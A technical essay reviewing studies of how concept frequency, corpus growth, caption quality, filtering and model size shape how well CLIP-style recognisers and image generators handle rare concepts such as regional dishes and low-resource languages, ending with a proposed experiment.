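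*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) relies less on the original captions, which it describes as often brief and incomplete. It converts each picture and each name in a long list of concepts into numbers, then assigns the picture to the concepts whose numbers are most similar. This method gives every picture some concept from the list, even when none fits, so if banku is not listed, a picture of banku counts towards the listed dishes it most resembles.

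### The log-linear result

Udandarao and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five corpora of three million to 400 million pairs, then compared those counts with the performance of 34 models. The concepts come from 27 standard test sets and range from goldfish and churros to particular models of aircraft.

Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, and the other 24 were image generators. CLIP is a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. Given a picture and a list of names, it picks the name that fits best. It cannot generate images, but the first versions of Stable Diffusion use its text network as their text encoder.

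Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of a concept's count $n_k$:

$$\text{performance}_k \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n_k$$

The constant $b$ is the gain from ten times as many examples. A concept with 100 examples needs 900 more to gain $b$, and a concept with 1,000 needs 9,000 more. The paper calls this an exponential need for data.

The table shows the average percentage of test pictures that one CLIP design, ViT-B-16, recognised correctly. Each column is for a version trained on a different corpus.

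| Matching pairs in the corpus | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 12.0 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 52.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 57.1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 27.5 | 45.7 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 70.7 |

Within each corpus, a tenfold increase in pairs is associated with a gain of 4 to 14 percentage points. The counts for rare concepts are unreliable, however. The version trained on LAION-400M scored 51.8% on concepts with a count of zero, almost the same as on those with a count of one to ten. The search probably missed many of the concepts with a count of zero, and the tagger is likely to miss rare concepts most often.

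The evidence from generators is weaker. The paper's main graph for them plots an aesthetic score, which is an automatic rating of how attractive a picture is. An attractive picture of the wrong bird can therefore score well. Other graphs use CLIP to measure how well the picture fits the prompt, but CLIP is bad at recognising rare concepts. At least ten of the 24 generators are versions of Stable Diffusion, so their results are not independent. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that the trend is less pronounced for generators, because the test prompts mostly name common things. They also acknowledge that human ratings from an existing benchmark did not follow the trend consistently.

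The researchers therefore ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew portraits of 360 public figures. Six volunteers compared each portrait with a photograph and said whether it depicted the person accurately, somewhat or not at all. The average score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of captions that name the person. This is the paper's most direct evidence that frequency predicts how accurately a generator draws a concept, though it covers only one model and only faces.

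A concept that is common in the corpus is more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain the curve even if frequency had no effect. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues examined a CLIP model whose training set lacked the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets. Its accuracy was much lower but still rose with the logarithm of the count. The same pattern appeared in a CLIP model trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts, though neither test involved an image generator.

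### Counts of combinations

Frequency matters for arrangements of things as well as for the things themselves. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) searched LAION's captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "astronaut riding a horse", and asked people to rate how well pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 fitted 769 such phrases. The more often a phrase appeared in the captions, the better the model did on it and the worse it did on its reversal. For "horse riding an astronaut", for example, it still drew an astronaut on a horse.

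For CLIP, the counts of single objects help predict how well the model handles combinations of them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used the same counting method to find test pictures whose objects had never occurred together in training. CLIP did nearly as well at finding the picture that fits a caption for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success rose with the logarithm of the geometric mean of the objects' counts, which for two objects is $\sqrt{n_1 n_2}$.

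Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pictures of pianos and 100 of submarines. The geometric mean of the two counts is 1,000, and doubling either count raises it by the same factor. Doubling the submarines takes 100 new pictures, while doubling the pianos takes 10,000. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur, although they did not test this by training a model on balanced data.

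*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that CLIP is noticeably less accurate on pairs of concepts that rarely occur together relative to their separate frequencies. This suggests that CLIP's accuracy on two equally common concepts can differ depending on what else is in the image.

### Similar shares in different crawls

Udandarao and colleagues also compared concept frequencies across four corpora. The correlations between corpora ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the corpora were collected and cleaned differently and differ more than a hundredfold in size. In each corpus, over two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the corpus.

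If each concept's share of the images is similar across separate web crawls, collecting more pictures in the usual way should increase the count of each concept roughly in proportion. But the correlation between CC-3M and LAION-400M is 0.63, so the shares of individual concepts can still differ widely. The list of concepts also comes from test sets that are mostly in English and contain few regional dishes or costumes, so the result gives little evidence about whether the share of banku is stable.

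### The rarest concepts on the list

Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!" to test models directly on rare concepts. It contains 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the ocarina, the Tibetan mastiff and many species of bird. Half of these concepts matched fewer than 98 of LAION-400M's image-text pairs, or about one pair in four million. Researchers still use the set for this purpose, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026).

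All 40 CLIP-type models in the original test scored 12 to 37 percentage points lower on these concepts than on ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 kinds of object. Rarity is probably not the only reason, because many of the 290 concepts are hard to tell apart. A Cassin's finch would be hard to distinguish from other finches even if it were common in the training data.

Udandarao and colleagues found that the gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!". Their results for models trained on two LAION corpora also allow a rough comparison of model size with corpus size. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on ImageNet, then on "Let It Wag!".

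| CLIP design | Parameters | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 60.2, 32.9 | 66.6, 41.8 |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 67.0, 39.1 | 70.2, 44.2 |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 72.7, 46.6 | 75.3, 51.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | not tested | 77.9, 59.0 |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | not tested | 80.1, 63.5 |

For ViT-L-14, training on a corpus more than five times as large raised accuracy on the rare concepts by 4.4 points. Making the network six times as large, with the larger corpus, raised it by another 12.5 points. Both changes improved accuracy more on the rare concepts than on ImageNet, which suggests that CLIP models of this size are limited by both data and capacity, but more by capacity than by data. However, the comparison does not hold the length of training constant, and larger networks also tend to learn more from each example.

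Capacity looks less decisive in other results from the same paper. With the smaller LAION corpus, going from ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-14 raised accuracy by between five and seven points at every frequency in the earlier table, so the rarest concepts gained little more than the others. The choice of data also made a large difference. A ViT-L-14 trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered corpus, scored 63.0% on "Let It Wag!", about the same as the network six times its size trained on LAION-2B. ViT-L-14 evidently had the capacity to learn many concepts that it did not learn from LAION.

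Udandarao and colleagues also had three generators draw the 25 rarest of these concepts and 25 common ones. They then used a separate network to find the real photograph most similar to each generated picture. The photograph showed the right concept less often for rare concepts than for common ones, by 13 percentage points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and eight for Dreamlike Photoreal. The largest generator had the widest gap, but this is weak evidence that larger models don't handle rare concepts better, because there were only three models and their training data was not matched.

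### How many pictures a generator needs to imitate a person or a style

Verma and colleagues looked for the number of training pictures at which a generator begins to imitate a concept, rather than fitting a curve. They assembled 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 artists, one classical and one modern. For each name, they used a version of Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 pictures. A network that specialises in faces or art styles measured how closely these resembled the ten most similar training pictures of that person or artist. They then sorted the names by number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find the first point at which the average resemblance jumps.

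Fifteen participants judged whether the model's portraits of 40 celebrities were successful, and their judgements matched the threshold in 82.5% of cases. An art expert's ratings of 20 styles matched it in 95%.

Versions 1.1 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion had the same thresholds. Verma and colleagues match both versions with LAION2B-en, which has 2.3 billion image-text pairs, and version 2.1 with LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion. The last two columns below are based on those sizes.

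| Set | Threshold, versions 1.1 and 1.5 | Threshold, version 2.1 | Change in count | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 | +45% | −43% |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 | +58% | −38% |
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 | +65% | −35% |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 | +22% | −52% |

For celebrities, the threshold went from one picture in 6.3 million to one in 11.1 million. It would have stayed at 364 pictures if a generator needed a fixed count, or risen to about 926 if it needed a fixed share of the training data. The actual number is between these two values, and the thresholds for the other three sets are also between their corresponding values.

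Version 2.1 differs from the first series in its text encoder as well as its corpus, so comparing them doesn't establish that both count and share matter. Verma and colleagues think the encoder explains version 2.1's higher thresholds. To support this, they measured the threshold for politicians in all five models of the first series, which use the same encoder, and got 234 for four of them and 252 for the other. But those five models are also matched with the same corpus, so the result fits an effect of the corpus equally well. Separating the two effects would take two models with the same encoder but different corpora.

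The corpus sizes are also uncertain, because developers often filter a corpus before training on it. Suppose version 2.1 trained on only a quarter of LAION-5B, or about 1.5 billion pairs. If the filter removed pictures of celebrities at the same rate as other pictures, a person with 527 pictures in LAION-5B would have only about 132 in the training set, and the threshold would have fallen from 364 to 132 instead of rising. If the filter kept all the celebrity pictures, the share at the threshold would have more than doubled instead of falling. We cannot use the two thresholds to decide between a fixed count and a fixed share unless we know which pairs each model trained on.

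### Aliases and group photographs

Some names were far from the general trend, partly because a count for one name can miss pictures captioned with another. Verma and colleagues found only 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton, well below the threshold, yet the generator drew a recognisable likeness. Including captions with the earlier spelling "Thandie Newton" brings the total to 12,349. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same numbers, so pictures under one name also help with the other. Aliases explained most of the cases where the generator drew people better than expected from their counts.

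Other people had many pictures in the corpus, but the generated likenesses were still poor. Cacee Cobb, for example, appears in 706 pictures but is alone in only six. A group photograph doesn't show which face belongs to the name, and Verma and colleagues suspect that this prevents the network from linking the two. The same problem may explain why the threshold is higher for celebrities than for politicians. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities.

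A count does not measure this kind of data limitation. A dish that people photograph mainly as part of a full table might need many more pictures than one they photograph by itself.

### Whether captions match pictures

*The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities* (2024) uses the mismatch between captions and pictures to predict whether a model will generate a successful picture. Its training appearance ratio is the number of training pictures that depict certain things divided by the number of captions that mention them. If 1,000 captions mention both a piano and a submarine, and 600 pictures depict both, the ratio is 0.6. For prompts that name two or three things, the ratio correlated more strongly with successful pictures than existing measures of frequency did.

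One likely reason is that wrong captions harm training. If 1,000 captions name a dish and only 100 of their pictures show it, the network has 100 good examples and 900 that link the name to something else. In training tests, *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that false details and missing details in captions both matter, but that false ones matter more.

Growing a dataset proportionally multiplies its pictures and captions by the same number, so the training appearance ratio stays the same. If bad captions are the main obstacle for a concept, ten times as much data of the same quality might help less than the higher count suggests. A larger network would not correct the captions either, but pictures with better captions would help.

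New captions for existing pictures can help too. Brack (2025) compared generators trained on LAION's original captions with generators trained on captions written by a vision-language model. With the new captions, an automatic score of how well pictures fit their prompts rose from 0.602 to 0.658. The benefit is less certain for rare concepts, because a captioning model that does not know banku may replace the word with "a ball of dough in a bowl". That caption would be accurate, but it would remove the only link between the picture and the name.

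### What counts within one corpus cannot show

Rare concepts differ from common ones in more than frequency. They are often harder to tell apart, their names may be unfamiliar to the text encoder, and people may have taken fewer clear photographs of them. Samuel and colleagues argued that a generator may also have learned a rare concept and still draw it badly from most starting noise. Any of these could make performance rise more steeply with count across concepts than it would if more pictures of one concept were added.

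Even a perfect measurement of that relation would not distinguish between the two explanations. In a corpus of $N$ pairs, a concept's count is its share times $N$, so

$$\log_{10} n_k = \log_{10} p_k + \log_{10} N$$

Since $N$ is the same for every concept in the corpus, graphs of performance against count and against share have the same shape and differ only in the labels on the horizontal axis.

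Both explanations can also produce a straight line. Suppose that a generator learns a concept once it has seen enough examples, and that the number required varies between concepts from ten to 100,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The fraction of concepts learned then rises by 25 percentage points with every tenfold increase in count. Now suppose instead that it learns a concept once the concept's share of the corpus exceeds a threshold, and that the thresholds are spread evenly over four powers of ten. The fraction rises at the same rate. The two cases give different results only when $N$ changes. If the corpus grows tenfold in the same proportions, every concept's count rises tenfold but its share stays the same, so the generator learns more concepts in the first case but not in the second.

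The same reasoning explains how a smooth curve can coexist with the abrupt thresholds in the language experiments. Conversely, the algorithm that Verma and colleagues used searches for jumps, so it would probably find one even if resemblance rose steadily. Udandarao and colleagues fitted a straight line to likenesses of public figures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Verma and colleagues found a threshold of 234 pictures for politicians in the same model.

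Comparisons between corpora of different sizes show that a concept's share of the training data does not alone determine how well CLIP learns it. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 pairs, ViT-B-16 recognised 27.5% of test pictures after training on CC-3M and 61.3% after training on LAION-400M, even though the same counts make up a share about 125 times smaller in the larger corpus. Accuracy was also higher with LAION-400M when shares were about equal. It was 17.2% for concepts with ten to 100 pairs in CC-3M and 70.7% for concepts with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs in LAION-400M.

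That large difference cannot all come from proportional growth, because the corpora also differ in their captions, and CC-3M leaves out proper names. CC-12M and YFCC-15M are similar in size, yet accuracy at the same counts differs by up to 11 points. The starting corpus is also very small for the network. ViT-B-16 has about 45 parameters per pair in CC-3M but only 0.36 per pair in LAION-400M, so it may have unused capacity after the first few million pairs but not after 400 million. An improvement at that stage does not show that a web-scale corpus would benefit from growing tenfold again.

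A recent experiment with a generator suggests instead that the share of unsafe pictures in the training set matters more than their number. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on datasets that varied in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, such as violence and nudity. Every model trained for the same number of steps, and nine tenths of the test prompts were meant to elicit unsafe content. In the first version of the paper, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when 96,000 unsafe pictures made up 1.2% of eight million training pictures. The figure rose to 26.2% when the same 96,000 made up 9.6% of one million. With the share held at 1.2%, a training set of one million gave 21.5%, which is not significantly different from the result for eight million.

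Friedrich and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed amount of training, how often a model produces unsafe pictures depends on their share of the training data, not their count. The capacity account predicts this for proportional growth, but unsafe content was not a rare concept in this experiment. Even the set of one million pictures contained 12,000 examples, a share about 120,000 times that of a concept found in one of every ten million pictures. The experiment also measured how often a broad category appears in the output, not whether a generator can draw one particular dish.

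## What happened when an image-text corpus grew tenfold

To separate the effect of a concept's number of examples from that of its share of the corpus, researchers need to enlarge the corpus without changing its mix. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the largest experiment of this kind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They collected 100 billion web images with accompanying text, ten times as many as in the largest corpora reported before, and compared models trained on all of them with models trained on a tenth or a hundredth. Their results are the strongest evidence against the argument that a bigger corpus with the same mix cannot help with rare concepts.

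### The same mix with fewer repeats

Wang and colleagues removed harmful pictures and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. From the full corpus of 100 billion image-text pairs, they randomly drew 1% and 10% to make corpora of one billion and ten billion. They trained SigLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text much as CLIP does, on each of the three corpora. The models came in three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, the largest with about 600 million parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, which meant 100 passes over the smallest corpus, ten over the middle one and one over the largest.

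For a concept with a share of one in ten million, the three corpora compare like this:

| Corpus | Different pictures of the concept | Views of each picture | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Random sampling keeps the concept's share of the corpus the same, so the typical gap between examples of it during training also stays the same. Only the number of different pictures the model learns from changes, so an improvement would suggest a shortage of data rather than of capacity.

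### Common objects and household photographs

The table gives the error rates of ViT-H, in percent.

| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet objects | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Finding the COCO caption for a picture | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| Locating GeoDE photographs by country | 56.9 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
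| Naming Dollar Street objects | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Naming landmarks | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |

ImageNet and COCO, a standard set of captioned pictures, both lean towards Western subjects. Dollar Street contains household photographs from around the world, and GeoDE contains photographs of everyday objects from several regions. To test location, Wang and colleagues gave a simple classifier ten labelled examples per place and had it sort the rest using the model's internal features.

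Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs hardly changed the results on the Western tests, but it raised ViT-L's accuracy in locating Dollar Street photographs from 35.9% to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues analyzed both patterns with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which checks whether paired results differ consistently in one direction. The p-value was 0.9 for the Western tests and 0.002 for the cultural ones. There are only six cultural tests, and six pairs can't give a p-value that low, so the calculation presumably pools models of different sizes. Those results are not fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.002 suggests.

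Most of the improvement was in identifying where photographs were taken. On the three tests that require naming something, ViT-H gained at most 1.3 points when the corpus grew from ten billion to 100 billion image-text pairs. On landmarks, many of which are rare, it gained just over one point from this increase, compared with eight from the previous tenfold increase. In the poorest group of Dollar Street homes, it named 33.9% of objects correctly with ten billion pairs and 34.1% with 100 billion.

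A new picture may not help much more than a repeated one if the corpus already covers the subject well. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) studied networks that learn from pictures by imitating a teacher network. It found that using fewer different pictures for the same amount of training could improve results, make no difference or make them worse, depending on the dataset.

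### Rare languages

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on Crossmodal-3600, a set of 3,600 pictures with captions in 36 languages. Each model had to find the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption. The researchers classed seven of the languages as low-resource, each with less than 0.3% of the pages in the corpus. This test is closer to the banku problem than working out where a photograph was taken, because the model has to connect rare words with what they name.

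When the corpus grew from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, ViT-H's average error fell from 73.7% to 70.9% in the low-resource languages and from 43.1% to 41.8% in the others. The drop in the low-resource languages was larger in larger models, at 1.1 points for ViT-B, 2.1 for ViT-L and 2.8 for ViT-H. It exceeded the drop in the other languages by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, so the averages don't clearly support Wang and colleagues' claim that this difference widens with model size.

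Telugu, with 0.036% of the pages, gained the most. The ViT-H model found the right Telugu caption for 26.9% of pictures after training on ten billion image-text pairs and for 34.7% after training on 100 billion. Hindi, with seven times Telugu's share of the pages, gained only 1.7 points on the same task.

Results for Maori did not improve. Maori accounts for 0.001% of the pages, or roughly a million pairs in the largest corpus, and ViT-H still picked the wrong caption 99% of the time. A language may need a minimum share of the data before a model learns it, but bad data would also explain the result. Wang and colleagues identified languages by a tag on each web page, and pages tagged as Maori may contain little Maori. Either way, a million pairs were not enough, and a concept with a share of one in ten million would have only 10,000 pairs in the same corpus.

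### When the gains appeared

Results from earlier in training make the Telugu gain more convincing and the Dollar Street gain less so. After three billion examples, neither the model trained on the corpus of ten billion nor the one trained on the corpus of 100 billion has seen any example twice. Since the smaller corpus is a random sample of the larger, the two models should be equally good at that stage. The table shows how many percentage points the model with the larger corpus was ahead.

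| Test | Model | Lead after 3 billion examples | Lead after 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| | ViT-L | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| | ViT-H | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | ViT-B | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| | ViT-L | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| | ViT-H | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Finding Telugu captions | ViT-B | −0.9 | 6.6 |
| | ViT-L | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| | ViT-H | −0.4 | 7.8 |

The Telugu results fit the explanation that variety is the cause. The models start level, and the one trained on the larger corpus pulls ahead as the other begins to see repeated data. But on Dollar Street, the larger corpus gave ViT-B and ViT-H almost their whole lead before any data was repeated, so variety cannot explain it. Only ViT-L's lead grew much after that, by 3.4 points. The early leads might come from chance differences between training runs, although the larger corpus came out ahead with all three models,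 or from some unintended difference between the corpora.

The case against the simple argument therefore rests more on the language results than on the Dollar Street figures that Wang and colleagues put first. It is still strong, because all three models got better at Telugu while Telugu's share of the data, the size of the model and the amount of training stayed the same. Step 5 of the argument implies that this can't happen.

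### Raising the share of rare languages

In a further experiment with ViT-L, Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven low-resource languages to 1% of what the model saw by sampling the existing pairs more often. With the ten-billion-pair corpus, this lowered the average error in those languages from 77.1% to 72.0%. Training on all 100 billion pairs in their original proportions lowered it only to 75.0%, so resampling the smaller corpus helped these languages more than adding 90 billion pairs. Resampling also raised the error from 46.8% to 47.5% in the other languages and from 27.6% to 28.5% on the Western tests.

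The effect did not carry over reliably to the cultural tests, where average error rose slightly with the ten-billion corpus and fell by 0.7 points with the 100-billion one.

We can compare the two remedies for Telugu. The figures are the percentage of pictures for which ViT-L found the right caption.

| Corpus | Telugu at its original share | Telugu at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.9 | 19.0 |
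| 10 billion | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| 100 billion | 30.3 | 33.7 |

Neither explanation fits the whole table. The examples that gave 3.9% in the first row gave 19.0% at a higher share, so a shortage of different examples can't be the only reason for the low result. Ten times as many examples gave 23.3% at the original share, so lack of capacity can't be the only reason either. With Telugu's share at 1%, going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs added only 1.5 points.

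Raising the share also shows the model Telugu examples about 28 times as often in the same amount of training. With the largest corpus, Telugu may have needed only this extra exposure, since accuracy at its original share was still climbing, from 23.8% after 33 billion examples to 30.3% after 100 billion. With the smallest corpus, longer training did not help. Accuracy was 4.5% after three billion examples and 3.9% after 100 billion, although the model had seen 33 times as much Telugu by then.

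Raising Telugu's share of the data may have helped partly because of how models like SigLIP learn. SigLIP is trained to distinguish the text that matches a picture from the other texts in the same batch. A batch has about 32,000 pairs, so only about a dozen are in Telugu at the original share. A model that can just recognise Telugu script can then rule out nearly every wrong text. At 1%, a batch has more than 300 Telugu texts, and the model has to learn what they mean to tell them apart. An image generator doesn't learn by comparing captions, so raising a concept's share might help it less than it helped SigLIP.

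### Filters that remove cultural variety

Developers seldom train on raw web data. To measure the effect of filtering, Wang and colleagues trained ViT-L on three sets of five billion pairs: an unfiltered English sample, a set of English pairs that CLIP scored as good matches, and a set chosen by their own classifier, trained on web data. These are the error rates, in percent, after 30 billion examples.

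| Test | Unfiltered English | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western tests, average | 23.2 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Cultural tests, average | 49.5 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| Naming Dollar Street objects | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |

CLIP's filter improved the Western average by a point and worsened the cultural average by more than five. All three sets were the same size, so the harm came from which pairs the filters kept. One likely reason is that CLIP cannot recognise a good caption for something it has never learned, so a correctly labelled photograph of banku may look like a mismatch and be discarded. The second filter did, however, make ViT-L better at naming Dollar Street objects.

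If the filter removes rare concepts more often than common ones, a scrape ten times larger will yield fewer than ten times as many examples of them. LAION also filtered its data with CLIP.

### What a larger corpus left unchanged

Models trained on the largest corpus were no less biased about gender. They labeled a random ImageNet picture "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time, whichever corpus they were trained on. Links between gender and occupations such as "secretary" or "manager" did not weaken either. More data can teach a model what a rare thing looks like, but a larger random sample contains the same associations in the same proportions, so the model's defaults would be expected to stay the same.

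Wang and colleagues also built the ViT-L networks into PaliGemma, a model that writes text about pictures, and fine-tuned it on a range of tasks. With the image network frozen, the average score was 75.1 for the one-billion corpus, 73.7 for ten billion and 75.3 for 100 billion. These tasks include captions in 36 languages but few tests of rare cultural concepts, so a gain there could have gone unnoticed. Still, better recognition on some tests did not make PaliGemma generally better at writing about pictures, so it may not make image generators better either.

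### Whether the models were too small

Wang and colleagues don't consider model size a bottleneck in their experiment. They cite *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), in which Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues found that removing parameters from a network most harms under-represented features. They reason that cultural concepts would have suffered if their own models had been too small, but these concepts improved as the corpus grew.

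That improvement shows that the models had not reached the best they could do at their size. It doesn't show that a larger model would do no better, and their own results suggest that it would. These are the percentages of pictures for which each model found the right Telugu caption at the original share:

| Model | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 1.9 | 12.9 | 19.5 |
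| ViT-L | 3.9 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| ViT-H | 3.6 | 26.9 | 34.7 |

With one billion pairs, all three models failed, so a larger model helped little. With 100 billion, ViT-H did 15 points better than ViT-B. Even with ten billion pairs, ViT-H did better than ViT-B did with 100 billion. The same was true of locating Dollar Street photographs, where ViT-H was right 40.9% of the time with ten billion pairs and ViT-B was right 27.9% of the time with 100 billion.

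A larger model might only learn faster from each example, in which case a smaller one could catch up with more data. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted to their results allow a rough check. Training on the largest corpus never repeated an example, so extending that curve estimates the effect of an endless supply of new pairs. ViT-B's error in locating Dollar Street photographs levels off at 70.2% on the extended curve, whereas ViT-H had already reached 53.7%, and 64.6% even with the smallest corpus. If the curve is right, no amount of data in the same mix would let ViT-B catch up, which is how Huang and colleagues define a gap that requires a larger model. Such extrapolation is uncertain, and the Telugu results show no sign of a limit, since ViT-B was still improving steadily when training stopped.

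The size of the models also affects how much they lose from repetition. On Telugu, the gain from the last tenfold increase grew from 6.6 points in ViT-B to 7.8 in ViT-H. It would be tempting to conclude that the smaller model lacked room for the new examples. But *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that for language models, the loss from repeating data depends on

$$z = \frac{(R-1)\,M}{U}$$

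where $R$ is the number of passes, $M$ is the number of parameters and $U$ is the amount of unique data. Ten passes over the same text therefore cost a larger model more, so it has more to gain when new text replaces the repeats. If image-text models behave in the same way, the pattern in the Telugu gains needs no capacity limit to explain it.

I think model size and data both limited these models, and that their relative importance changed as the corpus grew. Wang and colleagues are right that more data helped at a fixed model size, but they go too far in concluding that size was not a limit.

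### Adding the rest of the world

Another experiment on capacity tested whether new material crowds out what a model already does well. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on image-text pairs from the whole web, 44% of them in English, and compared them with models trained on the English pairs alone. Earlier multilingual models had done worse in English than their English-only counterparts. Chuang and colleagues increased the worldwide models' training by a factor of 2.3 so that they saw as many English pairs as the English-only models. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

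| Model | English only, 13 billion views | Worldwide, 13 billion views | Worldwide, 29 billion views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 79.5 | not tested | 78.8 |
| ViT-H | 80.4 | 79.5 | 81.3 |

ViT-L got worse even though it was trained on just as much English, while the larger ViT-H improved. On a wider set of 26 English tests, ViT-L lost 2.3 points and ViT-H gained 1.9, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. ViT-H also did better in other languages when its training data included English. Chuang and colleagues conclude that ViT-L lacked the capacity for worldwide data and that ViT-H had enough, provided that training grew with the corpus.

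This is good evidence that capacity can be scarce in a network the size of ViT-L, but it comes from only two model sizes. Better data might also have removed the loss. DatologyAI, a company that specialises in preparing training data, reports in *Turning the curse of multilinguality into a blessing with principled data curation* that many such losses in language models come from poor data quality and a poor data mix, which developers can correct, rather than from a fundamental limit on capacity.

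Nor is it a test of proportional growth. Worldwide data change the mix, and that alone can make a large difference. When ViT-H saw 13 billion worldwide pairs instead of 13 billion English ones, its accuracy in naming landmarks rose from 52.8% to 65.8%, although its score for naming Dollar Street objects stayed at 37.2%. Chuang and colleagues also thin out common concepts before training. If a concept matches more than a set number of captions $\tau$, the program keeps each match with probability

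$$\frac{\tau}{\text{number of matches}}$$

and it keeps every match for rarer concepts. In the earlier English version of the method, $\tau$ was 170,000, so a concept with 1.7 million matches kept about a tenth of them. Slides by Chuang and colleagues warn that training CLIP on the raw web mix would give a bad model. Wang and colleagues did train on the raw mix, and their models still learned a good deal about some rare languages.

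### From recognising to drawing

All the models so far in this section match pictures with text and cannot generate images. Matching can require less knowledge than generating, because a generator has to supply every detail itself. A matching model can place a photograph in Ghana by the colour of a wall, without having learned enough about Ghanaian kitchens to draw one. It can also choose the right caption by ruling out the others.

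An image generator may also need more training data than a recognition model of the same size. In *Abra* (2026), Chickering, Lin and colleagues trained text-to-image generators with 60 million to two billion parameters. For a fixed amount of computing power, the loss was lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. An image token is a small patch of a picture, and a 512 × 512 pixel picture has 1,024 of them, so a generator with two billion parameters should be trained on roughly 390 million pictures. When Chickering and colleagues used the same networks to recognise ImageNet objects, the best balance was a larger network and fewer pictures.

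*Abra* does not show whether more data alone helps with rare concepts, for two reasons. First, it scores the models on overall measures such as loss, FID and how well pictures match their prompts, none of which would reveal whether a model can draw a particular rare dish. Second, it measures data by how many pictures a model sees in training. The largest model could reach the recommended amount without seeing any picture twice, so "more data" here also means longer training. The overall measures also lead to different recommendations. As computing power increases, the best FID requires the number of pictures to grow faster than the model, while the best match to the prompt requires the model to grow faster. A score for rare concepts could follow either pattern.

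*LongCat-Next* (2026) makes almost the full capacity argument, saying that training on web data uses much of a model's capacity to memorise repetitive patterns. It gives this as a reason for rebalancing its corpus of about 300 million pairs, but does not test the argument.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that a generator trained on 21.6 million selected pictures did considerably better overall than one trained on 187 million from open-source collections. The selection also changed the quality, captions and mix of the pictures, so the result shows that a larger corpus can be worse, but not why. The developers also found that their model drew Chinese characters reliably once it had seen each about 300 times. All the characters came from one training set, so what matters could be either the number of examples or their share of the set. Even after fine-tuning on a large set of Chinese pictures,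 they report, the model kept defaulting to Western faces and streets, including for prompts in Chinese.

No published study seems to have enlarged a generator's corpus in the same proportions and then measured how well the generator draws rare concepts. The closest is the small fine-tuning test in *Imbalance in Balance*, which used two pairs of concepts.

### A grid of models and corpora

The missing experiment would combine the design of Wang and colleagues with the generators of Chickering and colleagues. It needs at least three model sizes and three corpora, say ten million, 100 million and one billion pictures, with the smaller corpora drawn at random from the largest. Each of the nine models would train on one billion pictures, counting repeats. A concept that appears in one in a million pictures would then have 10, 100 or 1,000 different pictures, depending on the corpus, but every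 model would see it 1,000 times.

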